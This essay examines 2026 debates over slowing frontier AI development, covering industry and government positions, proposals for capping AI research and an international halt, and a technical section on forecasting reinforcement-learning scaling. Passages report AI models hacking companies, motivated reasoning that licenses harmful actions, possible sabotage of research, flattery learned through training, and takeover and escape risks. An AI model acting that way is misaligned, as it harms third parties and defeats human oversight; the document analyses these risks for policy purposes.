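George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, says the problem would remain even if frontier development slowed. According to Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026), he pointed to frontier models and open-weight models (which anyone can download) that are already capable of dangerous behaviour. Kurtz has a financial interest in this argument, since CrowdStrike sells protection against such threats and its shares rose nearly 14% that day. But he is clearly right in one respect,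 because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

Pachocki writes that there is now a narrow window for using the best available models to tighten the security of critical systems. This is a better reason to work on defence than to train a larger model. A company could stop training for several months and use the freed computing power for that work.

Whether defenders also need the next model depends partly on how closely others follow the leaders. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) quotes an estimate from David Bellamy, a research scientist at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, that his institute's open model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. If that gap is typical, defenders get roughly six months with each new level of capability before anyone can download it. A leader that waits three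 months alone loses half of that head start. If everyone waits three months, the gap stays the same and defenders gain three months to repair their systems. The defence argument is therefore mainly an argument against waiting alone. It applies to a joint delay only if some attackers would ignore the agreement or already have an advantage that only a stronger model could reverse.

Pachocki himself warns that the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness. He also doesn't think any lab has sufficiently solved alignment, which creates a problem for his argument that he doesn't spell out. The defensive models must be aligned because they would need deep access to the systems they protect. An untrustworthy model would already have the access that an outside attacker has to work for.

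### Learning from the runs themselves

Pachocki describes deep learning as largely an experimental science and gives two examples of safety methods closely tied to general progress. The first is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which he calls key to training the early AI assistants. People compare a model's answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and RL trains the model to give answers that the second network scores highly. The second example is chain-of-thought monitoring, which became possible through advances in reasoning models. Earlier models wrote out much less reasoning, so overseers had little to read.

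The first example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, only partly supports him. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in 2017, after testing it on simulated robots and Atari games. They were interested in safety and didn't need a frontier model to find the method. But other researchers needed large language models to discover how well it worked on them and how it went wrong, for instance by teaching models to flatter their users. Chain-of-thought monitoring is a better example, because there was hardly any chain of thought to monitor before.

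Some failures may also appear only in heavily trained models. Pachocki describes how a model that generally thinks "aligned" thoughts can learn motivated reasoning after heavy training on very hard objectives, reinterpreting those thoughts until they permit whatever achieves the goal. He thinks this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model. Researchers would be unlikely to find this failure in a small model that has learned to solve number puzzles, since it has no elaborate principles to reinterpret.

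Pachocki hopes that increasingly automated research will produce new alignment methods, and that developers can use them to build a safety case (a structured argument that an activity is acceptably safe) for each more capable model. He reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because of OpenAI's long-running work. If so, capability and alignment can improve together, though his essay gives no measurement for the comparison. He concedes that progress in alignment may not outpace progress in intelligence by enough.

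This argument comes close to opposing every kind of delay. If people can learn certain things only from larger runs, a delay by all developers will postpone that knowledge just as a delay by one would. But the argument doesn't establish how quickly one run should follow another. Researchers learn from an experiment by studying its results, and a developer could spend months studying a capable, poorly understood model and still be learning useful things. A failed experiment may also harm outsiders, as it did in July when Hugging Face was affected without having agreed to take part.

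### Competition between companies

Gene Munster, an investor at Deepwater Asset Management, predicted in September that AI companies would not slow down measurably. Asianet Newsable reports that he cited the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing ahead whatever the others do, but all would do better if they all held back. He compared the proposed slowdown to a car going from 200 miles per hour to 195.

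In a statement on standards for superintelligence, OpenAI says that its pause in September came at "a real competitive cost", and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other labs are following comparable standards. The strong form of the argument against waiting alone is that a careful developer loses customers, staff and eventually its influence over how others build AI, while the industry moves about as fast as before. OpenAI concludes that companies need shared standards so that the cautious ones are not at a disadvantage. The prisoner's dilemma supports the same conclusion, since each company has a reason not to wait alone but all of them have a reason to wait together.

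Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, holds almost the opposite position. In an essay published on 10 August, he wrote that any policy slowing American model releases "even by a month" could endanger American leadership, as Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports. He told Axios that he worried more about centralised control of AI than about any of the specific risks others discuss.

On 15 September, three days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, Zuckerberg argued on X that any lab that neglects alignment will fall behind, because people won't want agents that fail to do what they ask. He added that legal liability pushes companies in the same direction, according to Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom*. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse system by several months to work on safety and security, without first asking everyone else to do the same. Later that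 month he told NBC News that each lab should take the time it needs, but that the industry did not need to coordinate, The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reports.

Meta's leaders therefore accept a delay by one developer but oppose a collective one. Zuckerberg's August and September statements are hard to reconcile, because if a single month matters to American leadership, several months at Meta should have mattered too. Perhaps Meta's delay didn't matter because other American labs were ahead and kept going, but the leading labs can't rely on that.

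His faith in the market is most convincing for failures that customers notice. Customers will leave an agent that ignores its instructions, but they might keep using one that completes the job by quietly breaking into a third party's computers. Liability is meant to cover the second kind of harm. In the November essay, Amodei rejects the claim that liability alone is enough, and Mowshowitz, who quotes him, agrees that the incentives don't line up. Meta's own record suggests one reason, which is that even a penalty large enough to get a company's attention can come years after the product. In August, Meta agreed to pay some $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of states that it had misled the public about the harm its social media could do to children and teenagers.

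Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that wants a pause, replied more bluntly to the August essay. He mentioned at least three recent hacks of other companies by AI models, including one of Meta's, and asked why Meta thought that it or anyone else could control something far more capable (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

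David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, also thinks that worried companies should restrain themselves. Huang and Isaac quote him in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown* as saying that the easiest way not to build superintelligence is to agree not to build it. He objects to companies demanding a regulatory framework before they will stop. That is a fair challenge to their motives, but it doesn't answer the complaint that a company acting alone hurts mainly itself and slows the industry very little.

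Smaller developers worry that a joint slowdown would protect the leaders. Bellamy told NPR that in an industry-wide freeze, whoever had the strongest model would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, said that a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of the few labs with the most computing power and money. Four customers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow down.

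These objections are strong against a freeze on every company at its current capability, but weaker against a rule that applies only above a certain level of capability, because the followers could catch up while the leaders waited. OpenAI's statement proposes thresholds of roughly this sort, though much would depend on who set them.

### The US administration and China

President Trump applies the competition argument to countries. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that in mid-September he played down that need and said he didn't want to cede the edge to China. He called the idea that AI could destroy the world a "hoax". Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) explains that Trump sees leadership in AI as a central part of the contest with China and wants minimal regulation to preserve it.

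The administration has since accepted some safety measures. Trump brought the developers to the White House, where they agreed to let outside evaluators into their labs and took on other obligations. In October, Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, said that the country had to "lead and lead responsibly". According to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race*, a presidential advisory council under Sacks will study the risks.

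Trump still opposes slowing down. On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management, and that the United States would not allow anything that would "control and stifle" it. Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) reports that he rejected "globalist" regulation, but Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports the word as "robust". Only the first version would leave room for strict national rules. A day later he said that he and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed to "some joint guardrails", but he gave no specifics, according to Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026).

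The fear of losing to China is a reason not to slow down alone, but a poor reason to reject an agreement that would slow both countries, provided that each could verify the other's compliance. Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama, has proposed a negotiated freeze on training and releasing new models until both governments can ensure that leading AI will not escape human control. The administration has left little room for such an agreement, so it opposes more kinds of delay than its main argument justifies.

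Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz, who usually wants more caution than Amodei, agrees. The government already uses one of these ways, a Commerce Department rule issued in November and meant to keep Chinese companies from using American-designed chips in data centres in Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries. The better such controls work, the longer American developers can wait without losing their lead.

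### Benefits that arrive later

A delay also means going without whatever the better model would have done in the meantime. OpenAI says it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and that AI is already speeding up science and helping people find treatments for diseases. Pachocki hopes that future aligned AI will develop new therapies and bring broad material abundance. In his August essay, Zuckerberg promises everyone PhD-level tutoring.

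The most serious version of this argument is about people who are ill now. Cancer kills nearly ten million people a year. If advanced AI will eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean close to a million more deaths. The argument is stronger against a joint delay than against a delay by one company, because if only one company paused, the others might still produce the same treatments.

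A similar calculation can also favour waiting. Suppose AI will bring equal benefits every year for a century, so a year's delay loses about 1% of the total. If a disaster would destroy all of those benefits, the delay is worthwhile when the extra year of care lowers the chance of disaster by more than one percentage point. If the disaster would destroy only ten years' worth, the extra year has to lower its chance by more than ten points. The answer depends heavily on whether the worst failures are reversible. The calculation also counts all benefits equally, although people who die during the wait gain nothing from a safer technology later.

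It is also unclear how much of the benefit requires a larger run. The Townhall opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) cites an estimate that frontier developers spend less than 40% of their computing power on running models for users. It proposes that they commit at least 75% to serving businesses, researchers and the public, and stop racing toward recursive self-improvement. According to *Mark Zuckerberg critica apelos para desacelerar desenvolvimento da IA* (2026), Zuckerberg made a similar case in September, writing that devoting the great majority of computing power to serving people is one of the best ways to develop AI safely, and that Meta has committed to doing so.

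Pachocki's essay gives this complaint some support. He believes OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research with more focus, but the company gives priority to self-improvement and automated alignment research. Its next large run may therefore serve science only indirectly. But the models that people now want to use against cancer came out of earlier large runs, and a developer that had stopped scaling in 2024 would have much less to offer.

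### Whether larger runs will change much

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, thinks that fears of superintelligence rest on a poor idea of intelligence. He argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to people to machines. In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He is writing about AI in general, but the argument also applies to RL. Training on mathematics and code might produce a model that is superb at both, but no amount of extra computing would give it the result of a biology experiment that nobody has done.

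In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, and that his worry requires only that the trend continue past human level. He also complains that Pinker seems to have doubted further progress at every stage since 2019.

Others make narrower claims about RL itself. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated that further gains from RL require very large increases in computing power, and some researchers argue that it mostly brings out abilities the base model already has. People can accept either claim without supporting faster scaling, and Ord has written a book about the risk of human extinction. Even Zuckerberg told his staff in 2026 that progress on agents had been slower than he planned. But The Decoder reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said at the same meeting that the company's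 next model was using about ten times as much computing power as the last, so Meta evidently still expects gains from a larger run.

If larger runs bring little improvement, no delay of any kind is needed, but a delay would also do little harm, because the next model would add little to defence or medicine. This reasoning does not apply if the gains are large but narrow and come in hacking, which is well suited to RL because a program can check whether a break-in worked.

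## The case for capping or halting development instead

Amodei and OpenAI would let development continue as long as a company can show that its next step is safe enough. Researchers at the AI Futures Project, a group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, think that nobody can show this yet and that governments should limit the work directly. One of them, Alek Westover, made the case in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), published on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay. Westover describes a system in which a company must persuade outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control before deploying it. If the auditors are not convinced, the company must halt development until it addresses their concerns.

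### Dangers that a deployment check would miss

Westover imagines a magic box that always correctly predicts whether deploying a given model would directly cause harm. He thinks it would still be a mistake to rely only on blocking the deployments it flags.

One reason to cap or halt development is that a foreign government or criminal group could steal a powerful training method from the company that discovered it, even if the company decides never to deploy the resulting model. Westover points to press reports of outsiders getting into Anthropic's systems. He admits that weak security doesn't obviously mean developers should pause today, because somewhat better models might help them secure their systems, and they could pause then. But he objects that a deployment check leaves security out of the decision.

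The check may also come too late. Westover compares relying on it to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is should brake early, in case the brakes are weaker than expected. Governments need time to negotiate, and a company's promise to stop once things become dangerous is hard to believe. A company that slows down now makes a visible sacrifice, which gives others a reason to take it seriously.

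He expects the check to affect companies' behaviour too. If they can get into trouble for deploying a model that misbehaves, they have a reason to keep their strongest models in-house and to avoid tests, such as hacking exercises, in which the models might do something bad. Outsiders would then know less about what the models can do.

### Why he expects weak cases to pass

Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while the companies pressed them to let progress continue. He expects the auditors to give way and the companies to carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval".

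The release of GPT-6 Astra gives this some support. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) says that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. It adds that since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. But the testers had no power to block Astra, so the episode shows what happens when testing is voluntary. Auditors with legal authority might have delayed the release until they had better evidence. OpenAI had also paused its largest training run for several weeks to improve security and run more tests, at considerable expense.

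Figures from some of Westover's colleagues show how hard the auditors' job would be. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, calls a limit on each company's estimated risk its best guess at the ideal system, but says the system needs preparation and could go badly wrong. In its example, assessors put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if companies go at full speed, and at about 40% under a well-run system that keeps the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, the 40% figure works out to roughly a 1% risk per company per month, a rate that would reach a combined 40% after about 17 months. Aviation regulators, by comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

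The percentages are only illustrative. But if one assessor put a company's monthly risk at 0.3% and another put it at 3%, their estimates would fall on opposite sides of the limit, and neither would have an established method for proving the other wrong. Westover wants researchers to develop a science of risk assessment, but thinks slowing down should start before they finish.

He has two smaller objections. A regulator judging complicated cases without clear principles could favour some companies for reasons unrelated to safety. The system could also pause development for too long, which would delay AI's benefits and might let an adversary build powerful AI first. This second objection is in tension with his preference for an international ban, which could last much longer. A ban that included the adversary would address the danger of falling behind, but it would delay the benefits even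 more.

### If the check comes during training

Westover writes mainly about permission to deploy a model, whereas OpenAI's guidelines concern whether a frontier training run may continue. This difference changes how strong his objections are.

An earlier check weakens the objection about stopping too late, because it can halt work on a dangerous model before the model is finished. But a model may still acquire a dangerous ability between two checks. The objection about theft also partly remains, because intruders can steal the methods for making a model before the model exists. Researchers often work out these methods in smaller experiments. A training check would cover this danger only if the company also had to show that its methods were secure.

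There is still no compelling way to argue that a model is safe, and this problem may be worse during training, because an auditor would have to judge a model that will change before the run ends. But the company would only need to show that it can contain the model for the next stretch of training, which is a narrower claim than that millions of people can use it safely. The July attack on Hugging Face showed that even containment can fail.

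Favouritism and excessive delay remain possible no matter when the check takes place. The incentive to hide models from the public would mostly disappear, because keeping a model in-house would no longer avoid the check. But a company could still be reluctant to run a test whose result might stop its training.

### Limits on AI research

Westover would ideally have a competent organisation continually decide how much and what kind of AI research is safe. He doesn't think people could agree on such an arrangement or write it into law, so he proposes simpler rules as a stopgap.

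One proposal is a six-month lag before companies can use a new model for AI research. A company that finished a model in January could sell it to the public at once, but its own researchers would have to use older models until July. His colleagues suggested nine months in their August post. The rule slows research most when models are improving very quickly, because a six-month-old model is then far behind a new one. When models are improving slowly, the old model is nearly as good and the rule has little effect. The lag also delays when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims.

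Amodei has proposed a similar but shorter wait of 60 to 90 days. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Andrew Yoon of the safety non-profit CivAI objects that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Westover also suggests a stricter version that would forbid companies from doing AI research with any model made after January 2026.

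Another possible rule is a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Westover mentions a limit of zero, or of 10% of what they were using at the end of 2026. The August post pursues the same goal by setting minimum shares for other uses. For example, a company might have to use at least 70% of its computing power to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for making models more capable.

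Safety research and capability research overlap so much that a regulator would struggle to tell them apart. The AI Futures Project therefore wants companies to publish the results and most of the code from the safety share. A company that used this share to improve its models would be paying for work that its competitors could use, so it would have little reason to cheat. But if companies had to publish too much, they might keep their best methods out of the experiments, which would make the safety research less relevant to their real models.

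A fixed cap has another weakness, which the same post acknowledges. It gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak, but that time would be worth more later, when the risks are greater and AI can help more with safety research. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, by the blogger felipecalerof, also favours a hard cap on research computing but proposes saving the slowdown for these later stages. felipecalerof thinks six-month pauses in training and bans on new data centres have large drawbacks if governments use them alone.

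### MIRI's plan for an international halt

Westover wants these domestic rules to lead to an international ban that would last until there is a science of building powerful AI safely. He links to a plan from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan as a draft treaty. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide limit on computing power, drawing on the treaties that restrict nuclear and chemical weapons.

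MIRI's *Summary* (2026) sets out limits based on the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

| Size of run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²² operations | Inspectors must approve and monitor it |
| Above 10²³ operations, for post-training | Prohibited |
| Above 10²⁴ operations, for any training | Prohibited |

These limits are very low. If DeepSeek's chips ran at a third of their peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the RL run for R1-Zero would have taken about 1.2 × 10²³ operations, slightly more than the plan allows for post-training. Pretraining the base model would have taken about 3.2 × 10²⁴, more than three times the limit for any training. MIRI notes that about 30 models had exceeded 10²⁵ operations by 2025. Without the separate limit on post-training, developers could use RL to make an existing model much more capable.

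The United States and China would sign first and govern the agreement by unanimous consent. Countries would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. A technical body would inspect the code and data for each monitored run, and could pause the run if it found something alarming. It would also track the production and sale of advanced chips. MIRI thinks this is feasible because the supply chain depends on a few companies, notably Nvidia, the chipmaker TSMC and the equipment manufacturer ASML.

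Better methods could eventually let someone build a dangerous model with less computing power, so MIRI's plan would also restrict research on more efficient AI chips, on training across scattered computers, and on methods that significantly move general-purpose AI toward superintelligence. Narrow uses such as medical diagnosis would remain legal. But deciding whether a method moves AI significantly toward superintelligence requires much the same judgement that Westover doesn't trust auditors to exercise. The plan avoids this problem for large training runs, where inspectors can count operations, but not for research.

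If a country or company tried to build superintelligence anyway, the signatories could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, carry out limited cyber or military attacks on the facilities. A signatory could leave with a year's notice, and during that year the others could act to stop it from keeping the means to build superintelligence.

### Whether anyone could enforce the limits

The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require companies to slow down now with almost no preparation, though it says some measures might need Congress. A reader commenting on its site argues that no existing law clearly gives the government this power. The reader says the Defense Production Act was meant to make factories produce more, and a court might not let the government use it to make data centres do less. The reader adds that writing a federal rule often takes 12 to 24 months, and a judge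 could then suspend it. If this one commenter is right, a new rule could come too late to be much use as a stopgap. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would supply the missing authority. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced development until Congress passed comprehensive rules.

Companies could act sooner by agreeing among themselves, but Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that competition law might treat such a deal as an illegal agreement to restrict output. Existing exemptions offer only partial protection.

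Someone would also have to check compliance. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable, but exempts safety and security work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work. The longer lag Westover proposes would have the same weakness if it included this exemption. If exemptions proved too easy to exploit, his colleagues would prefer to have none, and they would place auditors inside the companies. These auditors would still have to recognise when a model is helping with AI research, but that is a more factual question than whether a new model will be safe.

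International enforcement is harder because a government can hide more than a company can. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) acknowledges that verifying compliance and distinguishing harmless AI work from dangerous work would be difficult. The United States and China also show little sign of agreeing to anything so strict. MIRI replies that governments often lack the will for a policy until a crisis suddenly changes their minds. It proposes starting with smaller steps, such as shared warnings before major training runs and joint tests of inspection methods.

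### Whether China would catch up

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones. Chinese developers get much of their progress from the United States, for example by training on the output of American models and copying methods American labs have already tested. The article estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. An American slowdown would therefore slow China too. The AI Futures Project similarly expects China to need about a year to catch up if American development halted.

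A stricter cap would use up more of the American lead. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the leading American labs have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each halving of American computing power would shorten the lead by a little over three months. A cut to 10% would shorten it by nearly eleven. This crude calculation treats all computing power as if it went into research, but it suggests that the United States would keep much more of its lead under a moderate cap than under Westover's stricter one.

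A year might not be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. It would resume research only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as it could without losing to China. Westover's fallback in that case includes sabotaging Chinese development to lengthen the American lead. If China knew of this plan, the talks could be harder.

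Even supporters of a global pause disagree about whether careful companies should stop without one. Scott Alexander thinks that if these companies stopped and their worried employees quit, but no agreement followed, less careful people would be left in charge. Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

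An agreement could also create a new danger if it collapsed. Countries might by then have accumulated many chips, and AI could advance very quickly if they suddenly used them for training. The AI Futures Project's own plan for a joint slowdown, which would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, includes a way for each side to destroy the other's computing power if the agreement broke down.

### The cost to defensive work

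A halt would also stop developers from building the stronger defensive models that Pachocki wants. They could still use existing models for defence, and the 70% rule would leave more computing power for this. MIRI's plan lets the technical body authorise specialised training for narrow safety purposes. A worldwide halt would make it harder for attackers to train stronger models, but they could still use those they have already downloaded.

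An early halt could hurt alignment research more, because it would leave researchers with weaker models. Amodei raised this objection to a pause in 2023.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want governments to prepare now but intervene only once automated AI research crosses a defined danger threshold. Companies would then move resources from the riskiest research into defensive and commercial work. The researchers aren't certain that even this would do more good than harm. Their approach would preserve more of AI's benefits than a halt, but someone would have to set the threshold correctly and notice in time that a company had crossed it.

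## Can the outcome of a run be predicted from a smaller one?

A danger threshold would be easier to set if developers could forecast how capable a training run will make a model. They can forecast a good deal about pretraining runs, sometimes from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. The first large public study of such forecasts in RL appeared in October 2025. That study and a later one tested forecasts on language models, but only up to two or three times the compute of the runs the forecasts were based on.

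### Why pretraining was easier to forecast

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of text and the compute. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by roughly the same percentage. A developer can therefore train several small models, plot their errors, and extend the curve to estimate the error of a much larger one. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models that used no more than a thousandth of its compute.

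In RL the model writes its own training data, so the data keeps changing as the model does, as Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*. Pretraining text stays the same throughout a run. If one RL run happens to reinforce a lucky idea early on, its later rollouts will differ from those of an otherwise identical run. Reward is also a rougher measure of progress than prediction error, which has a clear meaning in information theory and tends to fall smoothly. People design rewards largely by rule of thumb. A game might give a player nothing for finding a key and a large reward for opening the door, so the average reward stays flat while the player is learning and then jumps.

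Pretraining developers have also settled on similar methods, while RL developers still change theirs from one model to the next, and a curve that fits one method may not fit another. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), most of them working at Meta, call RL scaling "more art than science". They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours trying to change that.

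### An S-shaped law

Khatri and colleagues propose this law for a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

- C is the compute that the developer has spent on RL, in GPU-hours.
- R(C) is the model's expected score at that point, meaning the average share of correct attempts on problems held out from the training set.
- R0 is the score before RL begins.
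- A is the ceiling, the score that the curve approaches as compute grows without limit.
- Cmid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain. When C equals Cmid, the fraction in brackets is 1 and the gain is (A − R0) / 2.
- B sets the steepness. With a higher B, more of the gain comes in a short stretch around Cmid.

On a chart with a logarithmic compute axis, the curve is S-shaped. It rises slowly, then quickly, and then flattens below the ceiling. Pretraining researchers normally use a power law, which has no slow start, and Khatri and colleagues tried one on their longest run. When they fitted it to the data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, it gave a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean the model eventually solves every problem. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered the ceiling to 0.74. The S-curve gave 0.645 in both cases, and the real run levelled off near 0.65. Far beyond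 Cmid the two formulas are almost the same, so a power law also finds the right ceiling if researchers start the fit late enough, but by then they have used much of the run's compute.

To see what the law is for, suppose a model starts with a score of 0.2 and B is 1. Recipe 1 has a ceiling of 0.6 and reaches half its gain at 10,000 GPU-hours. Recipe 2 has a ceiling of only 0.5 but reaches half its gain at 4,000 GPU-hours.

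| GPU-hours | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.314 | 0.350 |
| 10,000 | 0.400 | 0.414 |
| 14,000 | 0.433 | 0.433 |
| 40,000 | 0.520 | 0.473 |

The curves cross where 0.4 / (1 + 10,000/C) equals 0.3 / (1 + 4,000/C), which gives C = 14,000. A developer who compared scores at 10,000 hours would choose recipe 2 and score almost five points lower at 40,000 than with recipe 1. Recipe 1 passes 0.5 at 30,000 hours, and recipe 2 never does. With a good fit to the first 10,000 hours of each run, the developer could choose recipe 1 while it was still behind.

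### The ScaleRL experiments

Khatri and colleagues worked mainly with an 8-billion-parameter model. They first trained it to imitate worked examples of reasoning, then ran RL on about 53,000 mathematics problems, with 768 rollouts per update (48 problems, 16 attempts each). They kept 1,000 of the problems out of training and had the model attempt each of these 16 times after every 100 updates. They excluded the first 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly one pass through the problems, from their fits because early scores often stall or jump around.

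They started with an algorithm close to GRPO, without the KL term, and changed one thing at a time in runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL:

- The generating GPUs never stop for an update. They receive new weights in the middle of a rollout and carry on, and the training GPUs wait if they get eight updates ahead.
- When a rollout runs too long, the software inserts a sentence telling the model that time is up and it must answer.
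- The last layer of the network calculates in 32-bit precision, so that the software that generates text and the software that trains on it agree more closely about how probable each token was.
- The update caps the ratio *r* for a token that has become much more probable but still learns from that token. GRPO's clipping can drop such a token from the update altogether.
- Each problem has equal weight in the update, whatever the length of its rollouts.
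- The software divides advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch, where GRPO uses that of the group.
- Problems on which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed do not count toward the batch.
- Once the model solves a problem at least 90% of the time, the problem leaves the training set for good.

None of these ideas was new. The researchers undid them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each, to see which mattered in combination.

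### What changed the ceiling and what changed the speed

Switching to 32-bit calculation in the last layer had a surprisingly large effect, raising the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in the early experiments. Replacing a GRPO-style clipped objective also raised the ceiling by a wide margin, while leaving out uninformative problems and retiring easy ones raised it by less. Changing the advantage normalisation made almost no difference. Letting the generators run continuously mostly made the model reach a similar ceiling sooner.

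The effects were smaller when the researchers started from the full recipe, ScaleRL, and undid one component at a time. The ceiling stayed within about 0.02 of ScaleRL's, which is how much they would expect it to vary between identical runs. Going back to the older clipped objective, for instance, left the ceiling about the same but reduced B from 2.01 to 1.77, so the run was slower. Even the precision fix, which had earlier added nine points, made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although it helped a larger one.

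So the ceiling depends on the whole recipe, and a developer can't calculate it by adding up the contributions of the parts. The study is not entirely consistent about which parts affect the ceiling. Its abstract lists the choice of problems and the handling of slightly outdated rollouts among the details that mainly affect speed. But the detailed results show a higher ceiling when easy problems are removed from the training set, and an appendix states that the handling of outdated rollouts also changes the ceiling.

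Changes to the scale of training had clearer effects:

| ScaleRL run | Ceiling (A) | Midpoint (Cmid), GPU-hours | Steepness (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 billion parameters | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Longer rollouts (32,000 tokens, up from 14,000) | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Larger batch (2,048, up from 768) | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

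Runs with longer rollouts or larger batches start slower but finish higher, like recipe 1 in the invented example. According to the fitted curves, the standard run has made half of its gain by 2,542 GPU-hours, while the large-batch run has made only about 8% of its own. Someone who stopped both runs there would probably reject the large-batch run, even though it ends up better. Scout, a mixture-of-experts model, beat the smaller model's best score with a sixth of the RL compute.

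### How far the forecasts reached

For the runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 8,000 hours, extended it, and compared it with the later scores. For their longest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000. That run used about as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero, but on faster chips. For Scout, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 45,000. In every case, the later scores stayed close to the extended curve.

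These are good results, but the longest test was an easy one. According to the fitted values for that run, the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours, and doubling the compute took it to 98%. Even from a starting score of zero, that is a rise of only about three points, not much more than the two-point margin of error on the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues correctly predicted that the score would rise little further. That is useful to know before paying for another 50,000 GPU-hours, but it's much easier than forecasting a steep rise from the flat early part of the curve. The Scout test was somewhat harder, since the model went from 90% to 98% of its gain.

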